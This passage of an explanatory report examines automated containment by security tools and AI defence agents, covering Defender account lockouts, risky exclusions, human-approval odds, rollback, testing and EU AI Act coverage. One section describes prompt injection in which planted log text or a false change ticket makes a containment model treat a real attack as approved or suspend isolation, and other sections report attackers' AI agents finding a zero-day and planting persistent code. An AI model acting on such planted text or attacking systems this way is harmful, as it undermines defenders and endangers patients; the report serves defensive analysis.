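The test was also very small, so it doesn't show how much activity an attacker would need to simulate in a company with thousands of accounts, or whether staff would notice first. Enriquez wrote the paper as a student at the SANS Technology Institute. According to the institute's *Cybersecurity Research Papers* page, instructors guide and review research by master's students. The experiment shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is elsewhere.

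Microsoft's claim of at least 99% precision doesn't rule out this outcome. If an intruder really is using 18 accounts, disabling each one may count as a correct response, even though disabling all of them locks out the whole organisation. Microsoft says it tests new detectors without letting them act, then releases them gradually. That should reduce mistakes about individual accounts, but it doesn't limit how many accounts Defender can disable in total.

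Enriquez also observed confusion during a real incident in spring 2025. A user entered a password on a fraudulent website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The automation had probably worked as intended, but the security analysts didn't know Defender was making these changes. They mistook the changes for an attacker spreading through the network and called in senior staff.

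Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on, because turning it off materially increases their risk and even a few extra minutes can help an attacker. It recommended excluding selected users, devices or addresses where necessary, and said customers can reverse automated actions at any time.

The advice to keep the feature on is reasonable, since the experiment did not compare the harm from false signals with the harm from attacks that Defender stops. But reversing an action requires someone with enough authority who can still sign in. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, recommended careful tuning and warned that attackers could use an unconfigured system to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. Enriquez called for safeguards based on an account's privileges and limits on the effect across the whole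 system.

### Exclusions that shelter an attacker

Excluding every administrator from automated action would prevent the lockout in that experiment, but it would also protect an attacker who takes over an administrator's account. In an attack that Microsoft describes, intruders tried to encrypt files remotely with a compromised account. Defender had already contained that account, so the attempt failed on the computers Defender protected. Later that day, the intruders tried again with other compromised accounts. If one of those accounts had been on an exclusion list, the attempt might have succeeded.

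Administrators' accounts are especially valuable to attackers. Microsoft has added a function to Defender that contains powerful accounts when an attack has probably exposed their credentials, without waiting for anyone to misuse them. An exclusion intended to prevent lockouts would presumably also remove this protection.

Exclusions can cover more devices than engineers intend. Defender accepts exclusions for whole ranges of network addresses. A /24 range contains 256 addresses, and a /16 range contains 65,536. If an engineer excludes the larger range to protect a few medical devices, an attacker's device with an address in that range is also exempt. The engineer can add a name and a note to the exclusion, but Microsoft's instructions do not include an expiry date, so a temporary exclusion for a migration could remain for years.

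Selective isolation leaves an attacker fewer connections to use than exempting a whole device does, because an infected imaging terminal can keep its connection to the archive but lose the rest of its network access.

### Planted text and false records

Prompt injection could cause a language model to treat a real attack as an approved test. An enforcement point can block a misled model's forbidden requests, but it can't make the model request isolation when the network needs it.

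The damage can be greater if the model also supplies the information the policy relies on. For example, if the model sets the maintenance window from descriptions in change tickets, an attacker could suspend automatic isolation by writing a ticket that falsely describes an approved migration. This would work even if the enforcement point applied the maintenance rule correctly, because the rule would rely on the false ticket.

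The hospital can block this route by taking the window from a separate field that only authorised staff can change. The model may still read the description to understand the incident, but its summary must not change the permissions. Before allowing an isolation, the enforcement point can also require sensor data that links the target to the alert. This makes it harder to plant false information, although an attacker who controls the target may be able to produce suspicious activity there too.

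Testing can reveal some weaknesses before a model has access to real systems. The SANS Technology Institute's *Research Review Journal* (2026) summarises a study in which Adam Wilson automated tests of written guidelines meant to reduce prompt injection. Developers can run the tests whenever they build a new version. The study covers language-model applications in general, not containment agents, and an attacker can always write text that the tests do not include.

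Structured records are safer than free text only if attackers can't edit them. An attacker with access to the hospital's inventory could mark a compromised laptop as supporting patient care, and the policy would then stop the security tool from isolating it. The hospital could require a second person to confirm any new protection before it takes effect. This would delay explicit protection for a newly installed pump server, though the hospital's allow list would normally protect it in the meantime.

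### Safeguards and their costs

An organisation can reserve two administrator accounts for emergencies and bar automated tools from disabling them, so that staff can get back in after a lockout. In Enriquez's test, even one such account might have preserved access to the domain. But the same protection means software can't stop an attacker who obtains an account's credentials. Staff should therefore store the credentials offline, never use them on ordinary computers, and receive an alert at every sign-in. They also need to check periodically that the accounts still work.

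A cap on total actions limits the damage when many individual decisions are wrong. With a cap of three accounts per hour, the attack on the 18 test accounts would have disabled only three in the first hour. The same cap would hinder the response to a real attack. If an intruder controlled ten accounts, the intruder could keep using seven until a person stepped in or the next hour began. An attacker could also use up the cap on unimportant accounts before using a valuable one.

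The organisation can reduce that risk by setting a separate limit for administrators' accounts and calling a person before the software reaches either limit. It can also require the software to leave at least two administrators able to sign in, which protects access even if a limit is too high. Both controls need a shared count, as with the imaging terminals. A hospital can apply them to its own agent but not to Defender's built-in responses.

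Requiring two independent signals makes false alarms less likely but means missing more attacks. Suppose each of two detectors wrongly flags 1% of routine file jobs as ransomware and correctly flags 90% of real attacks. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of routine jobs, but only 81% of attacks. A company with 200 routine jobs a year would go from two false alarms a year to one in 50 years.

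Those figures don't hold if both detectors react to the same burst of file changes. At QNET, the two detection engines that Microsoft calls independent were both responding to activity on one computer, so a single deception might have fooled both. It would be better to combine sources that an attacker has to deceive separately, such as a sensor on the server and a storage system that detects unreadable files. However, waiting for the second source gives ransomware more time to encrypt files.

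Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can exploit a forgotten exclusion. An exclusion for a weekend migration should end on Monday, and one for a permanent medical device should need regular renewal by a named person. Somebody has to review the renewals, and a missed one could expose an essential system to automatic isolation at a bad moment. If the exclusion for a catheterisation monitor lapses on a Saturday night, the software should need a person's approval before isolating the monitor.

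## Human approval, time limits and reversal

Requiring approval on a Saturday night protects the catheterisation monitor from automatic isolation, but it helps against an attacker only if the hospital can reach somebody who understands the request and has the authority to answer it. If nobody answers, the monitor stays connected and the attacker keeps control of it. Some policies instead let software isolate a machine unless a person objects within a few minutes. Under either kind of policy, the operator needs to know how often the person it names could actually step in.

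### Four control states

Kang and colleagues define four control states for a defence agent:

| State | What the agent may do | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Propose actions | Approve each action first | A playbook waiting for an analyst's sign-off |
| Reversible automation | Take actions that staff can undo within a set time | Override or undo them | Isolating one computer for a few minutes |
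| High-impact automation | Take actions with serious consequences | Authorise them beforehand and review them afterwards | Freezing the account of a critical program |
| Halt | Almost nothing | Suspend the agent and take over | Stopping an agent that is locking out staff |

An alarm, a person's override or a corrupted software update can move the agent to another state. The operator's duties grow with the agent's authority. Reversible automation requires a risk assessment, logs, a working override and a rehearsed rollback. High-impact automation also requires independent validation and incident reports to an outside registry.

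The paper is unclear about when people have to approve a high-impact action. Its definition puts authorisation before the incident, but it also requires two approvals for such actions on accounts or customer-facing systems, and it faults the agent in the clock-drift scenario for alerting a person only after acting. If two people have to approve during the incident, the action is hardly automatic. An operator also has to decide what to do with machines the agent isolated before it was halted, since suspending the agent doesn't reconnect them.

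### How often an approver can intervene

Kang and colleagues treat human oversight as a quantity that auditors can check, the intervention probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ_O | s, t]

The override probability is the chance that a qualified person overrides an action within the time allowed, τ_O, given the control state s and the time t. It would be estimated from logs of acknowledged alerts, the availability of the override channel and confirmation of who is on call. Read literally, the formula would give a faultless agent a score near zero, because nobody would have reason to override it. A more useful measure is the chance that a qualified person could stop a harmful action in time.

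Suppose a hospital's software isolates a suspicious server after five minutes unless the on-call supervisor objects. Four things have to go right for the supervisor to stop a mistake. The percentages below are invented, and each covers only the alerts that passed the earlier steps:

| Step | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the supervisor's phone within a minute | 95% | 95% |
| The supervisor opens it within another minute | 80% | 30% |
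| The supervisor works out what the server does and decides in time | 50% | 40% |
| The supervisor has the authority and a working way to stop the isolation | 90% | 50% |
| **All four** | **34%** | **6%** |

The hospital has an approver on duty at every hour, but at night that person could stop only about 6% of harmful isolations. Giving the night supervisor full authority would raise that share only to 11%, because most alerts would still go unread.

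The third step may be the hardest to speed up. Elastic, which sells security software, says its own team took 30 minutes to investigate an alert manually and its AI agents now take less than three. Help Net Security's *Red Canary AI agents accelerate incident response* (2025) relays a similar claim from Red Canary that its customers' investigation times fell from over 20 minutes to under three. Nobody could finish a manual investigation within the five-minute window at those speeds. With AI agents, the supervisor might receive a finished case with two minutes left, but would be judging one program's proposal on evidence that another program had selected.

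Those figures measure speed, not whether people catch mistakes. Red Canary also claims a "customer-validated" true positive rate of 99.6%, but customers who confirmed findings without checking them would raise that rate too. In the 2025 incident that Enriquez observed, analysts mistook Defender's changes for an attacker's. Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings without scrolling through them. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but in both, people had the information on screen and still misjudged it.

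Kang and colleagues accept a dashboard as oversight only if a qualified person can understand the agent's action and override it in time. They want the screen to show the affected systems, the agent's uncertainty, the consequences of the action and whether staff can undo it. For a hospital, the most useful line might be a plain statement such as "this server carries laboratory results for twelve wards".

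Human review passes the audit if 95% of overrides happen within the time limit and any required double approval is on record. A hospital that counted only answered alerts could pass even if its supervisor answered just ten in every hundred, all within two minutes, so every unanswered alert should count as a failure.

### The case for acting first

At QNET, the isolation finished 128 seconds after the first alert, so a person would have had almost no time to object. Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have given the attacker time to steal credentials and gain a lasting foothold. QNET's small security team relies on the software for the first five minutes of a serious incident and then looks for the cause.

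In one entry of Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, but in another this happened at about 09:23:20, the moment of the first alert. If the earlier entry is right, the attacker may have had up to 53 minutes before Microsoft began timing the attack. Earlier detection might then have helped more than fast isolation, though fast isolation would still have helped.

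In November 2026, Amazon Web Services published the investigation *Chinese-nexus actor's Cairn AI agents found a zero-day on their own*. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. The attacker gave AI agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to get shell access, which would let them run commands. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the agents found a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images, and went from mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

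CJ Moses, the Amazon security chief who published the findings, warned that such an agent finishes "faster than many security operations centers can manually triage an alert" (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*). AWS recommends that high-confidence detections trigger the response automatically, while people supervise the results instead of checking each action, according to a Japanese news report (Mynavi News, 2026, *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告*).

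The 11 minutes were the fastest part of a campaign that lasted about 48 hours and mostly failed. The agents spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database, and more than six hours trying passwords at another, so a person would have had time to respond to those attempts. Even on the MONAI Label server, the agents gained full control only in a later session, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). Amazon discovered the campaign because the attacker had left a server open to the internet, so the case doesn't show that a university's own sensors would have produced a high-confidence detection within 11 minutes.

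A decoy system run by AWS gives better evidence of attack speed. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that an attacking program took 94 actions there in 12.7 minutes. The program used a tool to steal planted credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool's description, and tested them within ten seconds. AWS is only moderately confident that the program was working without a person.

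If the program had worked at an even pace, isolation after 128 seconds would have stopped it after about 16 of its 94 actions. A 30-minute investigation would have ended long after the last action. Even isolation at QNET's speed would have come too late to protect the credentials, so the defender would also have had to cancel them.

### When the first minute does the harm

People can reasonably supervise a security tool by checking its results when the worst result is someone losing email on a laptop for a few minutes. But if the tool disconnects a catheterisation monitor, an order gateway or a cooling pump's controller, the supervisor may first learn of the mistake from the harm it causes.

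Giving a person time to object also has a cost, because the attacker can use that time. A window for objections is worth having on average if:

P × H > A

Waiting for human approval reduces expected harm only if P × H is greater than A, where P is the chance that a person stops a harmful isolation, H is the expected harm from isolating without asking, and A is the extra harm expected from the attacker during the wait. At the hospital, P is 34% during the day, so H has to be more than about three times A. At night, H has to be more than 17 times A, so the five-minute window gives the attacker time and saves few services.

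The policy should require a person to approve the isolation of any system where even a brief interruption does harm, and the system should stay connected if nobody responds. The hospital can follow Amazon's advice for office laptops.

A system doesn't belong in the protected group just because its name sounds medical. Researchers use MONAI Label to prepare labelled images, so isolating its server would usually interrupt research rather than treatment. An asset class called "medical imaging" would not distinguish that server from systems used to treat patients.

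### Undoing a command and undoing its effects

Releasing an isolated computer restores its network access, but it does not restore the information that staff missed in the meantime, as with the infusion-pump server, or reverse a trade that went through during the isolation. This explains why researchers classify the same action differently. Kang and colleagues count isolating one computer as reversible, whereas Vallabhaneni and colleagues, who would let software take only reversible actions, class disconnecting a computer as irreversible.

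Recovery involves noticing the problem, deciding to reverse the action, releasing the machine from isolation, reconnecting its programs and checking the service. Kang and colleagues measure recovery from the start of the rollback, which leaves out the time spent noticing and deciding. By that measure, a hospital could meet a five-minute recovery target even if nobody noticed the outage for two hours.

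Suppose software wrongly isolates an office laptop and the server that carries laboratory results, each for ten minutes:

| Stage | Office laptop | Laboratory server |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Deciding | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Releasing | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Reconnecting programs | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Checking the service | 1 minute | 40 minutes |
| **Total** | **12 minutes** | **60 minutes** |

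These times are also invented. The laptop's email catches up by itself, but laboratory staff have to restart links to other systems, enter the results they wrote on paper, and check that no request is missing. A doctor may also have made a decision without a result during the ten minutes, which a rollback can't undo.

Ten minutes without cooling would be worse for the plant's heated vessel. The liquid would warm from 80 °C to almost 88 °C and release heat about 70% faster than at the start, according to the same calculation that put the danger point at 21 minutes. Reconnecting the pump's controller would not remove that heat, and someone might still have to restart the pump by hand in the remaining 11 minutes.

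If the alert was real, staff also have to check that the attacker is gone. In the university attack, the agents hid their code in a file that the programming language Python loads whenever it starts, according to Help Net Security. Restarting the service on that server could have run the code again. Mynavi News reports that MONAI Label's developers advise owners of exposed servers to look for suspicious file changes before resuming service. This check takes time, and staff would be under pressure to skip it on a clinical server.

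Kang and colleagues require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action. The written procedure lists what the system depends on, which privileges staff need, the order of recovery and the final checks. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act until the operator retests the procedure. The people who use an irreplaceable service should set the time limit for it, because the security team knows how quickly it can release a server but not how long a ward can manage without one.

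### Expiry, staged containment, double approval and emergency override

Automatic expiry ends an isolation after a set period. Microsoft built it into the isolation function used at QNET so that disruption wouldn't be prolonged, but doesn't give the period in its account of the case. Expiry limits how long a forgotten isolation lasts, but it doesn't prevent the harm an isolation can cause in its first minute. The attacker's code may also survive on the machine and resume when the isolation expires.

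A time limit on isolation has to be longer than staff need to investigate and shorter than the service can tolerate. If an investigation takes 30 minutes and a ward can manage without the server for only 10, no time limit meets both conditions, and the hospital has to require approval or choose a milder action. If the software isolates an ordinary workstation, it can call an analyst before the time limit ends to decide whether to extend the isolation.

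With staged containment, software first blocks one suspicious connection, then limits the machine to the traffic it needs, and cuts it off only if that fails. A false alarm then does less damage, but a real attacker has more time and may notice the first block. The program in AWS's decoy tried five ways of sending data out and changed its approach when one failed, so blocking a single route may only send such an attacker to the next one. If the software escalates automatically, it can fully isolate a machine within minutes without anyone deciding to do so. Full isolation of a critical system therefore needs its own permission.

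Requiring two people to approve an action, like requiring two independent signals, catches more mistakes only if the second person doesn't just copy the first. Kang and colleagues pair a security supervisor with the person responsible for the login system, which helps because the two know different things. But requiring both makes a timely answer less likely. If each can answer in time on 60% of occasions, independently of the other, both can do so on only 36%, and the attacker continues on the other 64%.

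An emergency override lets staff release a machine or halt the agent without the usual approvals. Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to halt the agent and a record of every use. Two consoles that rely on the same login server would not be independent, because isolating that server would disable both. A telephone line to the network team and credentials stored offline would be a better second route.

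An attacker who obtains the override can reconnect a compromised machine or switch off the defence, and hurried staff can do the same by mistake. The hospital can reduce that risk by limiting the override to restoring the connections that care depends on. For the laboratory server, staff would reopen the link for test results and leave all other traffic blocked until somebody has checked the server's files.

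## Testing whether the limits hold

The supervisor's 34% chance of stopping a daytime mistake and the 40 minutes for checking the laboratory server are invented figures. A real hospital has to measure its own, and it needs several measures of reliability because a single score leaves out too much.

### Four measures instead of one

Suppose the hospital's enforcement point handles 600 requests in a year. It permits 400 and refuses 200, and none of the refused actions takes effect. Six permitted actions leave a service below its minimum. Ten requests concern attacks that need containment, and the enforcement point refuses three of them. With those nine errors, the hospital could truthfully report that 591 of 600 decisions, or 98.5%, were right, even though the policy obstructed the defence in three of the ten attacks.

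Separate measures keep these failures apart:

| Measure | What to count | What can make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions executed | Forbidden actions that took effect, through any tool | No tool attempted one |
| Harmful permitted actions | Permitted actions that took a service below its minimum | Nobody checked the service |
| Needed actions blocked | Refused actions that investigators later judge necessary | Few real attacks occurred |
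| Time to recover | Minutes from losing the service to having it back | The clock started when staff released the machine |

The hospital has to publish all three measures together, because a policy can get a perfect score on the first two by refusing everything, or on the third by permitting everything. It also has to define "harmful" before the test, for example as more than a minute in which fewer than two imaging terminals can fetch a test image. The longest recovery time matters as much as the typical one, because a single three-hour outage can do more damage than twenty short ones.

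### What 99% precision covers

Microsoft says its Defender product isolates a device only after a high-confidence verdict, "a threshold maintained at 99% precision". If so, about one isolation in a hundred cuts off a machine that no attacker controls. Microsoft gives this figure in its account of the QNET case but doesn't say how many isolations it covers, over what period, or who checked the verdicts.

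The figure measures detection and doesn't count interruptions to care or attacks that Defender misses. A vendor can raise precision by acting only on the most obvious attacks, but that would let more of the other attacks continue.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are:

precision = s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, or share of attacks that the detector catches, f is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all cases that are attacks. Take a detector with 95% sensitivity that wrongly flags one harmless case in a million, and give it 100 million cases:

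| Share of cases that are attacks | Attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

Both rows use the same detector, but attacks are ten times rarer in the second, so the same 100 false alarms make up a larger share of everything the detector flags.

The first row is close to a published figure. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% came from true attacks. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless alert in 10,000 would be about 49% precise, so 99% precision is a demanding target.

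A precision figure averaged over many customers' machines may not apply to one type of machine. Staff don't read email on a catheterisation monitor, so attackers may reach it less often than an office laptop, which would lower precision. The monitor also does the same few things every day, which could reduce false alarms and raise precision. A hospital could ask Microsoft for precision by type of machine, but it can't easily check the answer. If Defender isolates five clinical workstations a year, the hospital would need 20 years to collect a hundred cases.

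### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester sends the enforcement point 300 forbidden requests and it refuses them all. The failure rate could still be above zero. If each request has the same chance p of getting through, and the results are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

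(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%, so the system could still let through as many as ten of every thousand forbidden requests. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The tester needs about 3,000 clean trials to lower it to 0.1%.

A program can send 3,000 requests in minutes, but the formula works only for independent trials. Cedar gives the same answer to the same request every time, so 300 copies of one request count as one trial. Three hundred different requests about ten machines aren't fully independent either, because one wrong inventory record can affect every request about that machine.

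Attackers violate the assumption more seriously. The formula treats future requests as random draws from the same population as the test, but an attacker looks for a request that works and then repeats it. If a second security tool can isolate the image archive without a check, and the tester never tried that tool, the clean result doesn't measure the risk that an attacker will trigger it.

The site also changes after testing. If a hospital passes all 300 tests in January and moves its archive to another login server in March, the January result no longer describes its current network.

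### An evaluation with Microsoft Defender

Prinos and Brush ran into both problems when they tested AI defence agents with Microsoft Defender over nine days in May 2026. Both work for Horizon3.ai, whose product NodeZero carried out the automated attacks in the tests. The company benefits if customers conclude they need simulated attacks to check their security products. However, the agents used a design adapted from the company's earlier work, and the results suggest the agents contributed little.

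The laboratory had eight computers: three domain controllers, three Windows servers, one Windows workstation and one Linux machine. In each round, an agent chose Defender settings, software applied them, and NodeZero attacked the network for one to two hours. The agent then received the records and chose again. One agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, and the other used Foundation-Sec-8B, a smaller security model from Cisco. The researchers ran four paired comparisons with 20 attacks in total, four of them before either agent had changed anything. In six of the eight trials, the agents ended up choosing the same three protections.

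Defender cut short several consecutive early runs. Alerts left over from previous attacks had raised the machines' risk scores, so Defender contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero before it produced useful data. The researchers then wrote a cleanup program that closed old alerts, released isolated machines and reset the scores. It couldn't release contained users because Microsoft offered no programming interface for that, so somebody had to release them by hand in Defender's web portal. A hospital that plans to recover with a script should check for such gaps and include the manual work in its estimated recovery time.

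The researchers' first lesson is that Defender's telemetry can mislead a test. For some protections, it reports at most one event per process per hour, stamped with the time of the first occurrence, which is convenient for an analyst but can hide later events. A rule against stealing credentials from memory fired 55 times during 370 attempts, mostly or entirely on ordinary Windows activity (the paper is inconsistent about the details). Neither of the two main rules had a recorded block within a minute of a matching attack, although the hourly limit may have hidden some. NodeZero's log showed 15 actions that security software had stopped, but two were missing from the Defender records. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show why a hospital should test the imaging service directly instead of counting isolations in a vendor's log.

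The second lesson is that tests need to identify what caused each block. After the agents made their changes, Defender recorded 4,758 blocks. Only 51, about 1%, came from the agents' settings, and the rest came from Defender's own containment of accounts. The true share may be higher because of the hourly limit, and it varied greatly between trials. In one trial, the agent's settings produced five of only seven blocks. If the researchers hadn't separated the two sources, they might have credited an agent with blocks that Defender made. A hospital could make the same mistake about its own policy, or blame that policy for an outage that Defender caused.

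Thirdly, Defender's behaviour changed during the tests. An attack on 18 May led to 111 account-containment events. Two days later, in the same laboratory with the same settings, there were 991. New types of containment action also appeared in the records. Prinos and Brush attribute the variation to the vendor's automation, but they introduced the full cleanup only after the second pair of trials, so leftover alerts may explain part of the rise. Whether the product had changed or one run had influenced the next, the runs weren't independent.

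Defender also contained essentially one account, the one NodeZero used to enter the network, and did not contain the administrators' accounts that NodeZero used later. In Enriquez's test, Defender disabled all 18 accounts, so the outcome can depend heavily on how a tester sets up the attack.

Nobody used the eight computers for ordinary work, so the evaluation couldn't measure harm to services. It covered one product, one automated attacker and one network, and Prinos and Brush present it mainly as a testing method.

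### From recorded alerts to live use

A hospital can test its policy in stages, moving on only when the previous stage has gone well. It can begin with replay, running recorded alerts through the rules and comparing the decisions with what staff now consider right. Replay needs few resources and harms nobody. The hospital has to restore the inventory and change calendar as they stood at the time of each alert. Today's records may include a migration ticket that wasn't available to the enforcement point that night, so using them could make it seem that the policy had more information than it did. Replay also can't show how an attacker would have reacted to an isolation. The hospital can replay alerts only through its own rules, because Microsoft doesn't disclose Defender's decision logic.

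In the next stage, often called shadow mode, the software receives live alerts and logs what it would have done, but holds no credential that lets it act. Each morning, somebody asks the affected department what it would have lost. If the software proposed 40 isolations in a month and three concerned machines with a wrong role on record, the hospital has found three harmful actions that the policy would have permitted, without harming anyone. But if no real attack occurs that month, shadow mode can't show whether the policy would have blocked needed actions. It can't measure recovery either.

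Fault injection fills some of these gaps. Testers deliberately cause the failures that the policy should survive, after writing down the right response to each:

- Stop the change calendar, or leave it running with an entry missing.
- Record an imaging terminal as an office workstation.
- Move a test server's clock by 45 seconds.
- Have two agents request different terminals in the same instant.
- Send an isolation command through every other product that holds a credential.
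- Put false instructions into a log that the model reads.

Testers should also send forbidden requests straight to the enforcement point. A well-behaved model may never make one, as in the PocketAgents trials, which leaves the refusal untested. Most of these tests should run on a copy of the network, but a copy may lack the forgotten connections that cause real outages. The hospital should therefore repeat the most important tests on real equipment when the room is empty and staff are standing by.

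Limited live use comes next. The hospital might let its own software isolate 20 office workstations, with a low cap and an analyst on duty. For Defender, it can exclude most device groups, accounts and addresses from automatic response, then remove the exclusions one at a time. Excluded groups have less protection in the meantime, so this stage should be short. Staff can also isolate a healthy workstation and time the recovery until its user confirms that everything works.

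Any later change can invalidate these results. The hospital should rerun the relevant tests whenever there is a new rule, model version, inventory tool or login server. Vendors may change a cloud service without telling the customer, so the hospital also needs to run a short set of tests every week. If Defender contains a test account that it ignored last week, staff know they have to recheck the limits.

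### SecODD's evidence gates

Kang and colleagues build testing into a broader set of conditions. Their Mitigation Safe Harbor is a list of seven gates, and a deployment qualifies only if it passes all of them:

1. The operator has declared a versioned action envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions beforehand and can review them within the time limit.
3. Independent evaluators have supplied evidence from simulated attacks and shadow mode, within the declared envelope.
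4. Tamper-evident logs record the inputs, model and policy versions, confidence scores, commands, overrides and updates.
5. The operator installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff have several ways to override the agent, and they rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule.
7. The operator reports incidents to the competent registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

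Kang and colleagues intend the gates as a structure for judging whether an operator took due care. Despite the name, passing them gives no legal immunity.

The third gate requires tests within the declared envelope, but the bulk migration and the clock drift both fell outside it, so an operator could pass the gate without testing either situation. Kang and colleagues presumably want broader tests than the wording requires.

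The fifth gate can also conflict with the third. An update may change the agent's behaviour, so earlier evidence no longer fully applies. If the vendor's deadline is 48 hours and a full evaluation takes a month, the operator can't finish the evaluation before the update is due. It could run the short weekly set before installing the update, keep the agent in an advisory role for a day or two, and repeat the longer tests afterwards.

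After an incident, the framework summarises the operator's share of responsibility in a formula:

L = α × [action outside the envelope] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [a gate failed]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. P_int is the intervention probability, as before. The operator or its regulator would set the weights α, β and γ. A lower L means less of the responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent.

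Suppose all three weights are 1 and every gate holds. If the hospital's software isolates a server outside the envelope during the day, when P_int is 34%, L is 1 + 0.66 + 0 = 1.66. A permitted isolation at night, when P_int is 6%, scores 0.94. A forbidden isolation scores only slightly more, 1, if a supervisor is certain to be able to step in. A supervisor who seldom answers might also cause the gate on overrides to fail, and the formula would then count the same weakness twice.

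L doesn't include harm, so isolating an idle laptop can produce the same score as isolating a catheterisation monitor during a procedure. Kang and colleagues say the formula isn't meant to calculate damages, so the omission is more a limit on its use than a mistake. Investigators can use L as a guide to examining the envelope, the record of human responses and the gates, but comparing scores between incidents would mean little.

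Kang and colleagues' evaluation is analytic, so it provides no evidence that operators who pass the gates have fewer outages. They say the thresholds and weights still need calibration with shadow-mode records, override drills and incident reports from working security teams.

### Whether EU law requires testing

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to test "high-risk" AI systems before they go on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. A containment tool would benefit from this kind of test, but the Act may not cover such tools.

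An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas or electricity. The Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says the European Commission's draft guidelines make the same exclusion. On that reading, the Act's testing duty doesn't apply to a tool used only to contain cyberattacks on a power grid.

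The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives a narrower example of an exempt system than the recital does. The system monitors a grid's network traffic and alerts security staff, and it operates independently of the systems that control the grid. A tool that can disconnect an operator station does more than that. The same page classifies software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns, so a product that looks for both attacks and equipment faults might fail the "solely" requirement and lose the exemption.

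*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, added to the uncertainty by defining safety components to include those whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety. A containment tool that wrongly cut off the controller of the heated vessel's cooling pump would endanger the people nearby. A recital helps to interpret a law but can't override its articles, so somebody could argue that such a tool now counts as a safety component when it protects a comparable process in a water or power plant. The counterargument is that a security product isn't a component of the plant and that its maker never intended it for safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) can't settle this, because they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can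 give an authoritative interpretation.

The critical-infrastructure category doesn't list hospitals, trading firms or chemical plants by name. A second route covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so it could apply if a manufacturer built automatic isolation into a patient monitor. It is less likely to cover security software that a hospital installs on ordinary computers.

The high-risk rules also do not apply until 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate provision applies to systems intended for public authorities. Defender's isolation function is already in use, so the testing duty might not apply to it even if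 a court decided that such tools are high-risk.

A hospital that wants evidence from a vendor has to ask for it in the contract. It could ask for precision figures for each type of machine, notice before the automated behaviour changes, and a programming interface that can release every kind of containment. The vendor still can't test whether the hospital's inventory is correct or how long a ward can manage without its laboratory server, so the hospital has to run those tests itself.
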